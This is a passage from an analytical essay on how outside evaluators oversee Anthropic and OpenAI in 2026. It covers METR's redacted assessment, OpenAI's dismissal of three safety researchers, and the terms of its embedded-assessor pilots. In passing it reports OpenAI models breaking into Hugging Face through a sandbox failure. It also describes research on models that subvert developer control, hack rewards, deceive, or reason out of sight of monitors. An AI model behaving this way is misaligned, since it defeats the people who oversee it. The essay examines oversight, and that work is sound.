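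That makes it more important for other people to see the evidence. A reader can fairly safely accept a calculation from a competent stranger, but judgement about ambiguous evidence improves when people with different assumptions argue about it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, made a related case six weeks before the assessment, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young for auditing in the usual sense. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify or refute. An investor can rely on an accountant's opinion without seeing the ledgers because accountants follow established rules. METR has no comparable rules, and researchers will struggle to develop any if they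 can't see the evidence behind one another's judgements.

There are some good reasons to trust METR anyway. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, took no payment, and had publicly found fault with Anthropic's evidence in May. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not just confirming what it already believed. The reasons for doubt are the social ties that Gyges describes and METR's desire to keep its access to Anthropic.

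Anthropic could reduce the reliance on METR without publishing more by letting a second organisation, chosen by someone else, read the redacted evidence and report whether it agreed. A few more people would then know the secrets, but hundreds of employees presumably know many of them already.

### Were the redactions narrow?

Anthropic had said in October that it could require only narrow redactions. A month later it removed most of the best evidence.

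In Anthropic's defence, the redactions had a single stated purpose, and the company had said in advance that it would not publish computing and training information. Anthropic left METR's main conclusions unchanged, including uncomfortable ones, and let METR publish scores for models that customers had never used. McCandlish argued that the missing details could show other labs how to go faster. This is plausible because METR was asking what speeds up AI research, and a good answer would be close to instructions for doing it.

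But METR describes Anthropic's right to redact in this assessment as covering "any non-public information", which is broad. Anthropic had agreed to the project before it announced the October terms, so an older contract may explain the wording. Either way, the redactions removed most of what the evaluators considered important, while a promise of narrow redactions would have led readers to expect to see most of it.

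No independent party has said publicly whether each redaction was necessary. METR had judged each of the five redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report earlier in the year, but in November, according to Brinsa, it recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. METR's policy guarantees that it can say whether its findings depend on redactions, which is a separate question from whether the redactions were justified.

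The redactions had a narrow purpose but affected much of the evidence, because METR was assessing the trade secret itself. They would probably have done less damage in a different assessment. If METR had been checking whether Anthropic's monitoring catches misbehaving AI agents, the company could have redacted every training method without removing much of the relevant evidence. Anthropic could have warned readers in October that even a narrow redaction rule can remove nearly all the evidence when the subject of an assessment is a trade secret.

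Anthropic's stated reason also combines two concerns that are hard to separate. Amodei has called for the industry to slow down, and publishing methods that would speed up every other developer would work against that. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, which the company would want to do even if it didn't care about the industry's pace. Both concerns are reasons to withhold the methods. They are weaker reasons to withhold evidence that shows how fast AI development is moving but not how to speed it up, because the case for slowing down depends on other people believing that evidence. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redacted passages contained only such evidence without reading them.

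### The August Risk Report

On the same day, METR published a companion review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic had given METR a private version of that report as well. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

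The public and private versions of the Risk Report differ slightly on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Brinsa writes that the public version described AI as making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

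The public statement was Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false, but it omitted that the company was unsure whether the factor was slightly above or slightly below two. A competitor would have gained almost nothing from learning this. The omission matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when the company must take further precautions. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches a threshold under the policy when progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, rather than growth in computing or other resources.

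Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, but it told the public only that the figure was below 2. Most people would want to know how unsure the company was, and they found out because METR had read both versions. Anthropic had the right to remove the comparison from METR's reviews, and it deserves credit for leaving it in.

Cotra did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version. She concluded from the public text and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic was more cautious that week, telling prospective investors in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

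This suggests that the redacted report was still quite useful. An informed outsider could apply Anthropic's rule to it and publicly disagree with the company. But she could do so partly because the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause. If it required proof that AI was the main cause, her argument would depend on METR's 80% figure, which she would have had to take on trust. She also probably trusts METR's judgement more than a stranger would, since the assessors are her colleagues.

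### Perplexity

On December 4, Anthropic published another set of sensitive numbers about its models. A few days earlier, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become. They suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the company's perplexity figures and an offer to work together.

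To calculate perplexity, one gives the model a text and records the probability it assigned to each word that came next. If the probabilities for *N* words are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*), and a lower value is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

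With a perplexity figure from Anthropic, a rival can run its own model on the same text and see how far ahead or behind it is. The rival can't tell whether Anthropic achieved that figure with better methods, better data or more chips, so the figure is much less useful to it than a training method. Still, companies have usually kept such pretraining results to themselves.

Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Publishing the numbers helped him make that argument. Anthropic can evidently accept some loss of secrecy when it has a reason to, and here it wanted to influence how the industry might limit itself. METR's evidence on the pace of research is relevant to the same debate.

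The comparison doesn't prove that the November redactions were excessive, because the perplexity figures show how good some models are, while the material METR saw included how computing power was divided and forecasts for a future model. But forecasts lose their commercial value once the model is out, and training methods tend to spread through the industry as people change jobs. Anthropic could promise to release each redacted passage after a year unless it persuades METR that the passage is still sensitive. The evidence would by then be too old to guide a decision about the pace of AI in 2026, but outsiders could still check whether METR had judged it well, which they will want to know the next time Anthropic redacts one of its reports.

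## OpenAI's outside assessors in 2026: narrower access and who sees the full report

On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get employee-like access to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic had just made the same promise, and the public was still learning how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links the pledge to both events.

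OpenAI began with much tighter terms. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could read the raw chain of thought and question a version with fewer restrictions. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement and, as with GPT-5 in 2025, needed OpenAI's approval for what it published.

Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI named four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for how they should work. One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A list of subjects is closer to a contractor's brief than to employee-like access, because an employee who notices something odd can ask about it even if it falls outside the subject at hand.

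Apollo Research, which hoped to become one of the evaluators, asked for more access. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued on September 29 that such testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. A day later, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluation might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

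### Three dismissals

That same week OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on October 1. Its sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). It was easy to guess that the organisation was METR, because Korbak had been its technical contact at OpenAI while it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

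The three replied on October 8 with a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describe three quite different cases:

- Korbak dealt with METR during an investigation that had no precedent, and says he tried to follow the company's policies as they then stood. He wrote separately that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added.
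- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that he discussed this with directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do, and that she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

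Only Korbak's case clearly involves METR. Balesni's work was more likely to put information within a competitor's reach, because reaching a commitment among AI companies requires talking to them.

OpenAI disputes the researchers' version. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It said publicly that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It gave no details of what any of them had done.

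Outsiders can't settle this, and both sides could be right about Korbak, who may have broken a rule while doing his job in good faith. The clearest disagreement is about the rules. OpenAI calls them clear, while the letter says that policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time". An employer has good reasons not to discuss individual conduct in public, but OpenAI could publish the rules that applied in August without doing that or revealing how it trains a model.

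OpenAI had reason to care what METR learned. METR had begun its assessment of Anthropic on August 12, about two weeks before it published its findings on Hugging Face, so its staff were learning about two competitors in the same month. METR has strict internal rules for such situations, but OpenAI can't observe whether METR follows them.

A leak had also made secrecy a sensitive subject. On September 1 The Information reported concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model. In a letter eight days later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked how "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" in Astra would affect oversight. A recurrent model runs its internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Competitors would like to know whether OpenAI had made this work, and anyone responsible for monitoring Astra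 would need to know. The dismissed researchers deny being the source of the leak, and OpenAI has not publicly accused them of it.

### What the firings may do to oversight

Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to speak. They have a stake in the dispute, but employees could be afraid whoever is right. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak told METR, or which part of it got him fired, can only be sure of staying out of trouble by telling METR less. Evaluators would then lose information that their contracts didn't bar them from getting.

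The letter also predicted that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, but the prediction about access was more accurate.

### The four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they can, depending on the job, use intermediate model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible.

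**Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. If all six work full time, that comes to two years of one person's work, about four times what METR spent on its autumn assessment of Anthropic. They are looking for *subversion*, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's control over it or over later models. Apollo will test four claims:

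1. Training gave the models no incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests don't bring it out.
3. No model has attempted it during OpenAI's internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish one report on the incentives in training and another on the remaining claims.

Some of Apollo's verdicts will be more convincing than others. One clear attempt at subversion would refute the third claim, but a clean result on the second may only mean that the tests were too weak or that the model recognised them as tests.

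METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample intermediate versions of the model, records of what the model did in training, and the monitors' reports. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and can run experiments on the model. METR had already tested OpenAI's monitoring, and the two have provisionally agreed on another assessment of it.

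**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest public account of any of the four agreements. Its staff can read selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can also use a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing, equipment and a workspace. The two plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

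**Goodfire** specialises in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will help monitor training runs and find faults in them. Its assessments will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings as the work continues. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Its work may also make the models safer, but it is a weak check on OpenAI because its main job is to help OpenAI's staff and OpenAI recently considered buying it.

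### How OpenAI protects its secrets

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team before the pilot begins, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. DeepMind could have used a clause like this in 2015 to keep Elon Musk off its safety board. A company could also use such a clause to exclude a critic, since it can call almost anyone who talks to journalists a confidentiality risk. Readers could better judge how OpenAI uses the clause if they knew whether it had rejected anyone, and on which of the three grounds.

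The approved staff work on OpenAI's premises and use its devices. Because they will still remember what they saw, OpenAI's protocols also provide for cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

The careers of two of the dismissed researchers show the limits of a cooling-off period for assessors. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which evaluates the company. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, so he took whatever he remembered of its methods to a direct competitor, with no outside assessor involved.

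Transluce must show OpenAI its report before publication, and OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". That covers nearly everything an assessor learns inside the company. An assessor who objects to a redaction will probably have to win an appeal, although the word "request" suggests that it might be able to refuse. Transluce expects that the clause could prevent it from sharing its full evidence, and NPR reports that the assessors can publish after OpenAI has redacted confidential information.

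Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI also can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule is good but hard to enforce, because an unfavourable finding usually rests on some confidential fact, and OpenAI could truthfully object to publishing that fact.

Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. To take invented figures, if it found deception in 1% of test conversations with the released models and 20% with the internal one, its public report could include only the 1% figure. The clause is understandable, because rivals could use results for an unreleased model to estimate how good it is and perhaps when it will be released. But internal models can already do damage, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Anthropic accepted more exposure to competitors when it let METR publish capability scores for unreleased models.

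It is also unclear what happens when OpenAI releases the internal model. The commercial reason for secrecy would mostly be gone by then, so a sensible version of the clause would let Transluce publish its old results on release day.

The most unusual clause restricts how assessors can report what staff tell them. If an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that a monitor was switched off for part of a training run, for example, Apollo must ask OpenAI for an *attestation*, a formal confirmation that the statement is true, or establish the fact independently before reporting it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

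There is a case for requiring confirmation. Engineers misremember, exaggerate and speculate, and they may talk more freely if they know a casual remark won't appear in a report a month later. The requirement would also stop an assessor from basing a serious accusation on one disgruntled employee's word.

But a company can't easily attest to an opinion, especially one it disagrees with. The disagreement among Anthropic's staff about what had sped up their research was useful evidence in METR's report, but it would have been hard to publish under Apollo's rule. Readers also can't learn much from a refusal alone, since OpenAI might decline to attest to a statement because it is false, secret, or true but embarrassing.

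OpenAI also controls who takes part in the conversations. NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Six weeks after the dismissals, such an employee couldn't discuss a safety concern with Apollo without the company knowing they had made contact. Some would do it anyway, but the risk is greatest for those with the most damaging information.

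OpenAI can ask for a delay before publication, which gives it time to fix a flaw that an attacker could use. Security researchers often give software companies time to issue a repair for the same reason. A delay can also protect a short-lived secret, such as a release date, but it does little to protect a training method, which competitors would still find useful a few months later.

### What the assessors can say about the limits

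In return, the assessors secured the right to state the limits of their assessments. Transluce will report what additional access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess and explain how redactions affect readers' ability to judge its findings. Apollo calls these rights an essential part of the pilot.

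A refused request is often the most informative item on such a list. If Transluce asks for the results of a particular test and OpenAI says no, readers learn that the test exists and that an informed outsider thought it mattered. OpenAI therefore has some reason to approve reasonable requests, since refusals will appear in the report. The right is less useful when assessors don't know what to ask for. They can't request a document they don't know exists, and the restrictions on talking to staff make them less likely to find out about it.

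Disagreements about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also go to the committee directly. DeepMind's health reviewers had no comparable process. Their main recourse was to complain in public, and only about things they had found out.

### A committee as the reader of the full report

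Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The findings presumably include results for internal models, so at least one group outside management will read everything.

For some purposes, the committee is a better audience for the report than the public. Its members owe legal duties as directors, so they can read about training methods with little risk that a competitor will learn of them. OpenAI has also given the committee the power to delay a model's release. Because Transluce will report to a body with that power, its arrangement is closer to bank supervision than METR's at Anthropic.

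The comparison with bank regulators is flawed because the committee's members sit on the board of the foundation behind OpenAI, whereas a regulator doesn't sit on the bank's board. The members' loyalty makes them safe to trust with secrets, but also unlikely to publish them. If they read something alarming and settle it privately with management, the public can't tell whether they acted on the report or ignored it.

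In his letter, Senator Blumenthal says OpenAI had acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor and more prone to trying to evade monitoring. He asks why the company deployed it anyway, weeks after OpenAI's agents had hacked other firms. The committee had the power to hold Astra back. An outsider can't tell from the release alone whether the committee's members weighed the danger and accepted it, asked for safeguards first, or were not fully informed. The last possibility is plausible, because the former OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that he had given them inaccurate information about safety.

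Transluce's report should reduce that risk, because this time the committee will get its information from someone other than management. How much depends on whether part-time directors can judge a long technical report. Zico Kolter, the machine learning professor who became the committee's chair in 2024, is well qualified to do so. But a handful of directors can't replace the many researchers who would argue about a public report.

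Other people need the evidence for reasons outside the committee's job of overseeing OpenAI. If Transluce finds that a common type of test misses deception, Google and Anthropic would need to know, because they may be relying on the same type. A government deciding whether to slow AI development would also want to know about the internal models. The committee has no obvious duty to tell the companies or the government.

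A short public statement from the committee would help with some of this. After reading the full version, the members could say whether the redacted evidence supports Transluce's conclusions, whether they thought any redactions were unnecessary, and whether they had asked OpenAI to change anything. A competitor would gain almost nothing from the answers. The statement would also make the members responsible for a judgement that others could later check.

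### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Korbak and colleagues describe Altman's commitment as one to ongoing, employee-like access. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-like access, which nearly settles whether the commitment has been met, since Transluce negotiated the terms and had no reason to understate them. The access is also temporary, lasting six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo.

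Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to OpenAI employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values conversations with staff because "they help you find your blind spots". Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

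Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily invited credible assessors to do valuable work, but he agrees that the agreements fall short of the pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. The Accord is far easier to satisfy because it has no public rule on what an auditor may see. Mowshowitz hopes the pilots will lead to something better.

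OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. She added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The field has no settled standard, but OpenAI had examples to draw on. Charnock and colleagues had published their recommendations in September, and Anthropic had published its own terms a month before OpenAI did. OpenAI's terms include the escalation route that Charnock and colleagues wanted, and Apollo's two reports in four months may satisfy their call for quarterly reports, but a stay of six weeks or four months is not continuous assessment.

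Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, made a stronger argument. She said the assessors were getting deep access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use", chosen because they matter most for judging the company's safety claims. METR will have less access to documents and people at OpenAI than it had in its autumn assessment of Anthropic, but it will be able to experiment on intermediate versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. At Anthropic, it did not use the unreleased models at all. OpenAI's offer may well be better for finding out whether training is making a particular model deceptive.

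Narrow access makes it harder to find problems that nobody has thought of. The July escape was partly a failure of the sandbox, and an assessor reviewing the quality of alignment tests would have had no particular reason to look there. An evaluator who could read the engineers' messages and talk with them over lunch might have heard that someone was worried about the sandbox.

Fear of competitors explains some of OpenAI's terms well, especially the redaction of intellectual property and the silence about internal models. It doesn't explain why the terms are narrower than Anthropic's, because Anthropic has the same competitors and at least as much to lose. The September leak may be one reason, since a company that has just had a secret leak will want fewer people to know the next one, and only access limits achieve that. But approved lists and closed message channels also keep assessors away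 from gossip, personal data and complaints about management, which a company might want even without rivals.

Anthropic showed METR a lot, then removed most of the best evidence from the public report. OpenAI shows its assessors less and can also redact their reports. None of the four assessors had published findings by early December, so nobody can yet say how much OpenAI will remove.

| | OpenAI and its assessors, November 2026 | Anthropic and METR, autumn 2026 |
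|---|---|---|
| Access | Set separately for each assessment; Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides | Employee-like access for six METR staff; in the autumn assessment, Anthropic could refuse individual requests |
| Conversations with staff | Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking to anyone not on the approved list | METR held about fifteen interviews for its autumn assessment |
| Redaction | Intellectual property and other non-public information (Transluce); confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable (Apollo) | Narrow redactions under the October terms; any non-public information in the autumn assessment |
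| Publication | Assessors write their own reports, and OpenAI can ask for delays; no results on internal-only models (Transluce); staff remarks need attestation or independent proof (Apollo) | No veto for Anthropic; METR published scores for unreleased models |
| Statement of limits | Transluce and Apollo can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions | METR can say whether its findings depended on redacted material |
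| Escalation | Transluce can appeal to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which also gets its unredacted findings | METR's main public recourse is its statement of limits |
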